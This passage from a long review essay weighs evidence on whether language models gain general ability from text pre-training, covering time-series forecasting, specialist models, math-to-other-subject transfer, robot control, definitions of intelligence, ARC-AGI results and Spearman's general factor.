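Some of the public datasets may have been in the models' training data, so Gruver and colleagues also tested series that could not have been, and the method still did well. They attribute its success partly to the models' preference for simple and repetitive sequences, which suits series with daily or yearly cycles. Goldblum and colleagues measured the same preference in GPT-2. It is useful for many kinds of data, but a model could have it without understanding anything about electricity.

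### Forecasting without the language model

Other researchers built forecasters around language models and trained them on the series. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from three popular systems of this kind. They made three versions: one with nothing in its place, one with a single attention layer, and one with a single small transformer block. One of the three systems, OneFitsAll, is in effect a frozen pre-trained transformer built on GPT-2.

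On 13 datasets with two measures of error, at least one of the three cut-down versions beat the full system in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. If the full system and its three cut-down versions were equally good, a cut-down version would come first in 19 or 20 comparisons by chance. OneFitsAll therefore did about as well as its cut-down versions, and CALF did only slightly worse. Even equal performance is a poor result for a language model that adds so much computation. Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train on a weather dataset, while its cut-down versions took about two.

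Tan and colleagues also kept CALF's design but replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones before training, which is close to a matched control. The pre-trained version had the lower error in 7 of 16 comparisons and the random one in 9, mostly by less than 2 percent. They then shuffled the order of the inputs. If a language model helps a forecaster use that order, shuffling should hurt the full model more than versions with the language model cut down. On hourly records from electricity transformers, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 52 percent and the error of its cut-down versions by 50 to 56 percent.

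These results are compatible with Gruver and colleagues' success, because a language model can forecast decently without training on any forecasting examples and still add nothing once a small network has thousands of them to learn from. Tan and colleagues also trained on only a tenth of the data, where pre-training should help more. Time-LLM did about as well as the version that had no language model, and CALF did worse than a cut-down version of itself in 12 of 14 comparisons. This result fits the explanation less well.

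### Larger forecasting tests

Newer experiments with more data are more favorable to language models. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) trained T5 on a large collection of time series, starting from either text-trained or random weights. The networks that started from text-trained weights did better at all three sizes tested and with all three ways of turning numbers into tokens. The networks that started from random weights also stopped improving while the others continued, so Riachi and colleagues concluded that no amount of extra data would close the gap.

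That conclusion contradicts both formulas above, and it may be too strong. Among the networks with random weights, the larger ones had higher errors. This can happen when a large network has too little data, but also when poor training settings cause it to stop improving early.

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* that a copy of Qwen3-0.6B with random weights needed 6.8 times as many training steps as the text-trained model to reach the same forecasting error. To look for time series inside the text-trained model, they then ran Wikipedia passages through it and trained one linear map to turn its vector for each token into a single number, so that each passage became a curve. They trained the map only to make the curves varied and similar to real time series.

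Of 10,000 real series, 686 were the closest match to at least one of the curves from 1,920 passages. That number fell to 54 with random weights and to 4 with random tokens in place of Wikipedia text. On new passages, the average error between a curve and its closest match corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64, a moderate resemblance for the best of 10,000 candidates. Roger and colleagues conclude that the model transfers "representational geometry" rather than knowledge of what words mean. This fits the shared-structure explanation for transfer to forecasting, since text and measurements both have repetition, trends and long-range dependence.

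The largest study is a direct reply to Tan and colleagues. In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on 55 datasets together, then tested it on ten of them and on seven others held out of training. When they trained all the weights, text pre-training lowered the error on seven of the ten training datasets and five of the seven held-out ones. On the held-out datasets, the change in squared error ranged from a 27 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase, with a median reduction of about 4 percent. Pre-training helped most on series whose statistics drift over time.

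The inputs in the earlier pixel experiments contained no text, but Qiu and colleagues gave the model a written description of each dataset along with the numbers. Leaving out the description made forecasts worse, especially on unfamiliar datasets. Part of the gain may therefore come from reading English, which is a sensible use of a language model but not far transfer.

Pre-training of any kind may offer gains of only a few percent here. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared seven models pre-trained on time series, not text, with copies that had random weights. With the networks frozen and only a classifier trained on top, pre-training raised accuracy by 2.6 points on average. All seven models improved, but the gain was statistically significant for only one. If pre-training on the same kind of data adds so little, small gains from text count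 less against the general-knowledge view, though they remain weak evidence for it.

### Do better language models transfer more?

Lu and colleagues found that pre-training on text gave larger GPT-2 models no greater advantage on photographs than it gave smaller ones, and Ballout and colleagues' small T5 did almost as well as one nearly four times its size. Results in forecasting are mixed. Riachi and colleagues' larger text-trained networks did better at first, but the difference faded with training. Gruver and colleagues' forecasts generally improved with model size, yet GPT-4 could do worse than GPT-3. Qiu and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with the much more capable Qwen-3 and saw no consistent improvement.

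Riachi and colleagues report the clearest case of a better language model transferring less. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions, beats T5 on language tasks. On time series, it did worse than random weights for the first 6 million training tokens and worse than ordinary T5 throughout.

These results count against knowledge as the source of the gains, though they have other possible explanations. GPT-4 splits numbers into awkward tokens, and Gruver and colleagues think its training on human feedback made it worse at judging uncertainty. Instruction training may similarly have made Flan-T5's weights harder to adapt. But if these explanations are right, the benefit depends on details of tokens and weights that have little to do with how much a model knows. There is good evidence that transfer from text to code grows with scale, but the evidence is weak for transfer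 to photographs and measurements.

### Specialized models and simple rivals

Pre-training came to dominate language tasks after BERT. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it also dominates in three scientific fields. A foundation model is a large model pre-trained for use on many tasks, and the ones tested had mostly trained on data from their own field, such as DNA sequences. The paper compared them with small networks that learned only from each task's own data. An automatic search had chosen the design and settings of these networks for each task.

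On 18 genomics tasks, the tuned networks averaged 0.761 (higher is better). The best foundation model averaged 0.725, and one with 2.5 billion weights, pre-trained on 174 billion letters of DNA, averaged 0.697. An ordinary image-style network without the search averaged 0.694, so the foundation models would have appeared better if they had been compared only with that network. On satellite images, the tuned networks matched the foundation models.

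In forecasting, Xu and colleagues revived linear autoregression, a century-old method that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. A version that used at most the previous five steps had done badly in an earlier comparison. With up to 512 steps, the method matched or beat every open time-series foundation model they tested.

These models did not learn from text, so their results are weak evidence about transfer from language in particular. But the general-knowledge view is right only if training on text helps with DNA or weather, and even extensive pre-training on DNA itself gave no advantage over good tuning. The comparison dates from 2024, and newer foundation models may do better.

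### From mathematics to other subjects

Transfer within language models is between more similar tasks, but researchers can test it on models closer to the ones people use. Many developers now train models intensively on mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If this training teaches reasoning in general, it should also help with programming or science.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 models trained on mathematical reasoning and found that most did not carry their gains over to other subjects. To find out why, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. The other was trained with reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward when the final answer was right.

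| Test | Before | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
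| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Detecting made-up content (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Training a model to imitate solutions to mathematics problems nearly doubled its mathematics score but lowered six of its eight other scores. Reinforcement learning on the same problems raised all eight. So whether learning mathematics helps a model with programming depends on how it learned the mathematics, not only on what the two subjects have in common.

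Some of these changes probably reflect answer formatting rather than reasoning. A model that never learned to answer questions in a fixed format can score 10.7 percent on planning because the grading program can't parse its answers, and almost any training on problems with final answers would fix that. On the other three reasoning tests, imitation raised the average score by only 0.9 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 9.5. The score of 2.3 percent on HaluEval also looks more like broken formatting than lost knowledge.

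Huan and colleagues explain the difference partly by forgetting. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal vectors and word probabilities much less than imitation did, so it left existing abilities in place. The steady score on following instructions is consistent with this, but preserving an ability can't improve it, so the 11-point gain on programming needs another explanation. That gain is evidence of a reasoning skill that extends beyond the subject in which the model practised it, although it comes from one model and one set of problems, and programming is closely related to mathematics.

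### Language models driving robots

*OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how language models have come to control robots. In 2022, a team at Google used a language model to break a robot's chores into steps, but other software had to produce the movements. A year later, a Google model that could take in text and images produced movements itself, after training on 130,000 robot demonstrations. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, could specify the exact positions a robot's gripper should move to. It briefly led a benchmark of robot control, ahead of models built for robots, but it had to pause for seconds between movements, which is too slow for most real work.

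*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the company Playground, reports that by late November general language models held the top two places in the company's index of robot control, ahead of dedicated robot models.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, moving a chess piece to deliver checkmate and watering plants. A model first gets five practice episodes per task, with its weights fixed throughout the test. It then starts afresh in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout, and keeps only the notes and programs it wrote while practising.

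The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra had perfect scores on the piano and abacus tasks and at fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

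This is much better evidence of breadth than the studies of 2021 to 2023, which produced a separate specialist model for each task. Here, one set of weights handles all ten tasks after five rounds of practice, and the same model also writes essays and software. The failures count against a fully general ability, since loading laundry is no harder to understand than playing a tune, but they may partly reflect how hard it is to grip cloth with three fingers.

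What a robot's movement shows about a language model's abilities depends on what the model controls. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reported, in an undated article on earlier models, that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. If a model walks a robot by sending commands to such a controller, that shows the model can navigate, but not that it can keep the robot balanced.

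### When is a task unrelated to the training data?

The robot results are weak evidence about what text contributes. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, points out that systems such as Claude grew out of language models but now work with other modalities. Developers train them on images, large amounts of code and reinforcement-learning tasks as well as text. No one has published a version of Astra trained on everything except text, and a copy with random weights could not read its instructions. Without a matched control, researchers can't test the second and third steps of the argument: that pre-training causes the gain, and that language in particular is responsible.

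It is also hard to tell how far the transfer reaches. GPT-2 had certainly not learned to label flattened photographs before Lu and colleagues trained it to. But a current model's training data may include manuals for popular robots, programs that calculate joint angles, and videos or simulations of robots at work. In the humanoid test, the models act by writing and running code. Writing a program that moves an arm to a piano key may be a fairly ordinary exercise for a model trained extensively on programming, in which case the result would be near transfer from code rather than far transfer from language.

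Researchers can check for copies of a test in the training data, as Gruver and colleagues did by using newer series. But a task that is absent from the data can still be closely related to something in it. Artificial Analysis changed the rooms and the tunes between practice and evaluation, which rules out memorizing a scene, but the kind of task stayed the same.

The more widely a model has trained, the fewer tasks remain that are unrelated to its training. A system that has practised nearly everything people do on computers could handle a huge range of tasks with little far transfer. The difference hardly matters to users, but it is crucial to the claim that language gives a model something general, because the breadth may come from the training data rather than from an ability to go beyond it.

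A developer could measure the difference by training two copies of a smaller model on the same mixture of text, images and code, except that one copy would have everything about robots, joint angles and simulated movement replaced with more of the other material. If both copies then did about equally well with the humanoid after five practice episodes, the skill would have come from something more general than robotics. A third copy, trained without the robot material and with most of its ordinary text replaced by more code and images, would show whether language contributed much to the skill.

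## What general intelligence would require

Even if a language model carries something useful from text to photographs, proteins and robots, whether that makes it generally intelligent depends on the definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: all of them, the ones people can do, or the ones that matter. Fine-tuning gains are evidence about learning, so they count for much more under definitions that only require the ability to learn.

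### Reward in every computable environment

The broadest definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They take intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ returns an observation and a reward after each action, so it could be a game, a maze or an exam. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

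The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each additional bit needed to describe the environment. Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one because it favours agents that prefer simple explanations. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about 1 in a billion. Earning an extra 0.1 of reward in the first therefore raises an agent's overall score about 100,000 times as much as going from zero to a perfect reward in the second.

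Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It plays chess superbly, but chess is one fairly complicated environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and then mostly repeats whatever worked.

A T5 fine-tuned on ListOps does only one thing, like Deep Blue. But if the agent includes the fine-tuning procedure, it can learn in many environments, and pre-training on text raises its score wherever it increases reward. Environments that a shorter program can generate get more weight. GPT-2's gain of 5.8 points on flattened CIFAR-10 would therefore add almost nothing to the score, because any program that produces such photographs must be very long. A gain on ListOps would count for far more, because a short program can generate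 it, but neither GPT-2 nor Pythia gained much there from text. The preference for simple sequences that Goldblum and colleagues found in text-trained GPT-2 might count for more than either, if it helped in simple environments generally.

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent only on the reward it earns, regardless of what it learned before the test. They write that solving a hard problem immediately "is a matter of experience, rather than intelligence", but the formula doesn't adjust for experience. It scores a model trained on most of the internet the same way as one that starts with random weights.

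Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. That objection matters here because different weights could easily make the photographs count for more than ListOps.

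### Whether to charge for pre-training

A high score may reflect a good learner, or just a lot of preparation. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that with unlimited prior knowledge or training data, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

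and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters.

Chollet measures priors, experience and generalization difficulty against the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program's information that the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while learning, measured on the same scale. Generalization difficulty is the share that is still missing when the starting system is combined with the simplest solution to the training examples. If nothing is missing, the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence score.

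An invented example shows how measured intelligence depends on whether pre-training is counted. Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. A network with random weights starts with none of that information and needs 800 bits from its training examples. A text-trained network starts with 500 bits and needs only 300 more. Both reach the same skill, and the generalization difficulty is the same for both. If pre-training is counted, each network has used 800 bits, so they are equally intelligent. If it isn't, the text-trained network has used only 300 bits and looks 2.7 times as intelligent, even though the networks' behavior is the same in both calculations.

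Chollet's formula adds priors and experience, so it makes no difference which of the two the pre-training text counts as. The formula counts only relevant information, so knowing French history doesn't lower GPT-2's score for sorting pictures. But knowledge that transfers is relevant by definition, so it can't raise the score if it only replaces information the network would otherwise have got from examples. The score rises only if pre-training reduces the information needed from examples by more than the amount it supplies, which means it has made the network a better learner.

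Weights of a convenient size contain almost no information about any particular task, so if they let a network learn from fewer examples, Chollet's formula gives the network a higher score. Weight size is the most modest explanation of the gains, yet it could raise measured intelligence more than a large stock of transferable facts would.

Hernandez and colleagues' results on Python depend heavily on whether the pre-training text is counted. In the example above, the network pre-trained on text needed about 475 times less Python than one trained on Python alone. If every character of text counts too, it used about 170 times more data. Chollet's measure would presumably give a figure between these two, since most of the text had nothing to do with Python, but nobody can calculate it.

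In Chollet's formula, all the pre-training information relevant to a task counts against the system on that task. A defender of pre-training could argue that only a small share should count, because one round of pre-training serves thousands of tasks. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether pre-training is worthwhile. People don't start from nothing either, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill. For human-like intelligence, he would allow the basic knowledge that infants seem to have about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry. By these rules, comparing GPT-2 with and without text pre-training is a good test of what text contributes but not a fair comparison of intelligence.

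Chollet doesn't present this as the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

### Breadth at a human level

Other definitions don't depend on how a system got its abilities. According to Goldfeder and colleagues' survey, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and Morris and colleagues require a wide range of tasks at or above human level. By these definitions, the fine-tuning gains are almost no evidence of general intelligence, because each fine-tuned model does only one task. T5's 64.2 percent on ListOps is also unimpressive by human standards, since most adults with a pencil and enough time could get nearly all the answers right.

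Current general-purpose models are much better candidates for general intelligence. In a 2026 essay in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego argued that such models already have it at a human level. According to Johnson's description of the essay for the University of California, their standard requires breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or humanlike thinking, because no person is perfect or masters everything, and the human brain is only one possible design. Chen concluded that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

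The essay also responds to the complaint that language models need far more data than children do. In a passage that a reader quotes under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took one year. This doesn't answer Chollet, who separates skill from intelligence, because the master who needed one year would probably learn an unfamiliar game faster.

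Tim Maudlin, a philosopher, objected in the same discussion that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. We credit people with intelligence partly because we know roughly how they came to their answers, and he thinks we can fairly use what we know about machines too. Chollet's formula gives the table a score of zero, because the table contains every solution before the test starts and so never has to generalize. A definition based only on breadth cannot exclude the table, except on the grounds that it would be too large to build.

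Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that statistical prediction of tokens, which we know is how language models work, already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. On his view, establishing general intelligence would require showing behaviour that this mechanism can't account for. This requirement seems too strict, because any machine whose workings we understood would fail it, however capable the machine was, and so would people if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely.

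The reply that bears most directly on transfer is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They argue that the term AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it to success on benchmarks. One of their examples is an experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them. Few would infer that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else, and the same goes for a network that learns to sort ships from frogs. The paper lists "cross-domain transfer without task-specific tuning" among the things current systems lack. Fine-tuning is task-specific tuning, so no gain from fine-tuning could meet that standard, however large.

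*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own history and associations. Ballout and colleagues similarly move from "general knowledge" to "general AI". A model can have widely applicable knowledge without having the range of abilities that people usually mean by general AI.

### Whether people have general intelligence

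Chen and colleagues assume that people are generally intelligent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, disagrees. He said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that our feeling of being general is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His favourite example is chess, which people are terrible at compared with machines because the brain lacks the speed and memory to search through many lines of play.

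Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but wrote that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and AI foundation models approximate examples of such systems. He thought it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, even if they play it imperfectly.

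If generality means what a system could learn with unlimited time and data, fine-tuning gains are irrelevant to it. Pre-training changes how much data GPT-2 needs for a task, but not obviously what the same network could learn in principle, so a GPT-2 with random weights would be as general as one trained on the web. Hassabis evidently expects more of human-level AI than the ability to learn in principle, because he said in January 2026 that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AI (Fortune, 2026).

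Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, replied that a brain with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems, whatever it could do in principle. They say we feel general because we can't see the problems we are unable to handle. They also argue that a system with limited energy does worse on each task the more tasks it has to cover, so specialists outperform generalists. They would replace the goal of generality with adaptability, meaning the ability to quickly learn to outdo people at anything important.

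The argument about energy is strongest when effort spent on one task does not help with others, but with transfer it does. Training on text improved GPT-2's performance on photographs, so the text did not simply use up capacity that the photographs needed. But Xu and colleagues' small specialist networks matched or beat foundation models, so a few points of improvement from transfer may not outweigh the advantages of specializing.

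Of these standards, the fine-tuning results matter most for adaptability, because its natural measure is how fast a system learns something new. The evidence on that measure is mixed, since text pre-training made GPT-2 faster at learning flattened CIFAR-10 but slower at learning ListOps. Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend self-supervised learning, which is how language models train on text, as a promising way to acquire "generic knowledge". So someone can think general intelligence is a confused idea and still accept something close to Ballout and colleagues' claim about general knowledge.

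*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible because creating it would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. If that were right, no amount of transfer would be a step towards general intelligence. But developers trained today's language models without first having a mathematical model of the human mind, so it is unclear why the lack of one should make general intelligence impossible.

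### ARC-AGI and the learning of new tasks

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a test to go with his definition. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line until it hits an obstacle and bounces off. The test-taker has three tries to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires language or school knowledge. With so few examples of each rule, it should be hard to get a good score just by training on more data.

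For several years, AI systems solved few of the ARC puzzles. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of them by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scaling up pre-training on text barely helped, and even the language models of March 2026 did poorly when they had to answer without reasoning first. Progress came from systems that adapt during the test. Some kept training on the examples in each puzzle, an approach that *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) says can beat pre-trained models. Others, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, wrote out long chains of reasoning before they answered.

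More text pre-training improved results very little on the test Chollet built to measure general intelligence. This counts against the idea that text pre-training alone provides general intelligence in his sense. But the reasoning models started from text-trained weights, so text pre-training may have been necessary without being enough.

Developers may also have raised scores on this test by training models on similar puzzles. A model can invent millions of them, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation thinks something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, which matches ARC's colour code.

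ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, the controls or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player discovered in earlier ones. The designers tried to make every game new. If one program could solve two games with half as much code as two separate programs, they considered the games too similar. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games and 110 that the organizers keep private.

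The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person took on first playing the game. The penalty is quadratic, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets a quarter of the credit for that level. People can solve all the games. In March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A system could score 70.3 percent even if it finished every level, by taking about 19 percent more actions than the person on each level.

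This is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar tasks quickly. The model had to discover the goal as well as the method, and with the adapted setup it used about as few actions as a person. In the spring, *ARC-AGI-3* had described highly efficient adaptation of the kind that leads to major innovations as "still well outside our reach". Inventing a new scientific theory is much harder than solving a grid game, but the gap that the foundation built its test to measure closed within eight months, at least with the right setup.

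The score still penalizes only actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system can reason for as long as it likes without lowering its score. The score also doesn't adjust for what the model learned before the test. The designers try to control for that by making the games new, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of home-made games with similar controls and kinds of rules. A jump from 1 to 70 percent could come from better general learning, such practice, or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

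The 30-point difference between the two setups is also hard to interpret. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that performance on these games depends on perception, not planning. The designers had intended reasoning to be the hard part. If perception was the main obstacle, the March scores understated how well models could learn, and some of the later improvement came from better ways of perceiving the grid.

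Fine-tuning GPT-2 on photographs took many passes through the pictures and produced a model specialized for that task, but a matched control showed what text had contributed. In ARC-AGI-3, a single model learns each game from its own actions, but, as with the robot tests, there is no matched control. The game scores therefore support the claim that some current systems learn new tasks well, without showing that language is the reason. The cross-modal fine-tuning studies can show an effect of language, but the learning they measure is slow and narrow, so a network could benefit from text when learning photographs and still do very badly at the games.

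*ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Even a perfect score on its games wouldn't show this, because they test one kind of skill, in an environment that changes only when the player moves. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues more broadly that existing benchmarks don't cover everything general intelligence needs, so better scores can't show that a system has all of it.

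### Language models and Deep Blue

People once hoped that progress in chess would lead to progress in thinking generally, including, Chollet mentions, the AI pioneer Allen Newell in 1973. The hope was natural, because nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some more general ability to learn it. But a chess program may have reached the same level by a method that is useless for anything else.

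In an online forum discussion of GPT-3, one participant applied this lesson to language. GPT-3 was very good with language but arguably couldn't reason. The participant considered this the same type of evidence as Deep Blue's skill at chess, though much weaker. In both cases, optimizing a system for one task had produced great skill at that task without general intelligence. Others pointed out that nobody yet knew whether larger language models would learn to reason.

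Unlike chess records, text contains people's reasoning about nearly everything. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nost accepted that a model which captured every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities, because it would have to predict the next line of an advanced mathematics textbook or of an argument between economists. But nost doubted that any feasible amount of scaling would get close, and forecast that larger models would be smart only in ways that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, already was.

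In the same post, nost argues that fine-tuning is a better test of a language model than prompting. A prompted model only continues a text, and the prompt may not make clear that the continuation should be the right answer. Fine-tuning makes this clear by training the model to give right answers. On most of the tasks in GPT-3's original evaluation, a fine-tuned BERT-Large did about as well as a prompted GPT-3, which is about 500 times larger. If nost is right, the cross-modal gains may reveal abilities the models already had. But the more examples fine-tuning uses, the more likely it is to have taught the ability itself, and a network can learn a lot from 50,000 labelled photographs.

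Leading language models now reason well, so the forecast was wrong and the forum argument's premise no longer holds. A narrower version of its conclusion is still correct. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models improved when they began to reason at length before answering, and not from more text alone. So training only to predict text fell short of general intelligence at the scales people had tried, much as training only for chess did. The comparison with Deep Blue fails on what developers could do next. Legg and Hutter observed that if the rules of chess changed, Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. GPT-6.2 Astra can work out the rules of a new game by playing it.

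## Does success across many tests reveal one general ability?

When one language model does well at mathematics, law and programming, this naturally suggests that a single general ability explains all three. Psychologists have argued over the same inference about people for more than a century.

The argument began with Spearman (1904), who reported in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* that people's scores on quite different tests correlate positively, and proposed one underlying general intelligence as the cause. Later studies have also found positive correlations. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average across a wide range of human tests at 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means that scores on two tests show no tendency to rise together and 1 means that they rise in exact step.

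### How researchers extract a general factor

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores across many tests. To find one, a researcher rescales every test to the same mean and spread and computes the correlation between each pair. The simplest method, principal component analysis, then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from one test-taker to the next. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, this sum accounts for a share of the total variance equal to

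(1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component explains 5.5 ÷ 10, or 55 percent, of the variance in scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would explain 10 percent. Factor analysis, a closely related method, tries to leave out the part of each score specific to one test, so its percentages are usually a little lower (50 percent here). A test's loading is its correlation with the factor.

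A general factor describes how test-takers differ, not how good they are, so a group of language models could have a very strong one even if they all performed poorly. Ilić and Gignac mention studies that found a general factor in dogs, orangutans and deer.

Spearman also argued that the correlations have a single cause. If one factor produces them all, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on that factor. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 would then have correlations with any third test in the ratio 3 to 2. Spearman found roughly this pattern in real scores and took it as proof of a general factor.

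### Thomson's dice

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that the same pattern can arise when tests use overlapping sets of many small abilities. Suppose there are ten independent abilities, each with a variance of 1, and a test score is the sum of the abilities the test uses. If two tests use six abilities each and share four, each score has a variance of 6. Only the shared abilities make the scores vary together, so the covariance is 4 and the correlation is 4 ÷ √(6 × 6) = 4/6, or about 0.67.

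With only two tests, the four shared abilities might still be ones that every test needs. Two more tests remove that possibility:

| Test | Abilities it uses |
| --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| D | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

Every pair of tests shares exactly four abilities, so every correlation is 0.67, yet no ability appears in all four tests. (Abilities 9 and 10 matter only for other tests.) A researcher who saw only the scores would report a strong general factor. By the formula above, the first principal component accounts for 75 percent of the variance, and the correlations fit Spearman's pattern perfectly because they are all equal.

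The tests would still correlate without such a tidy arrangement. If each test drew six of the ten abilities at random, two tests would share 3.6 on average, and their average correlation would be 0.6.

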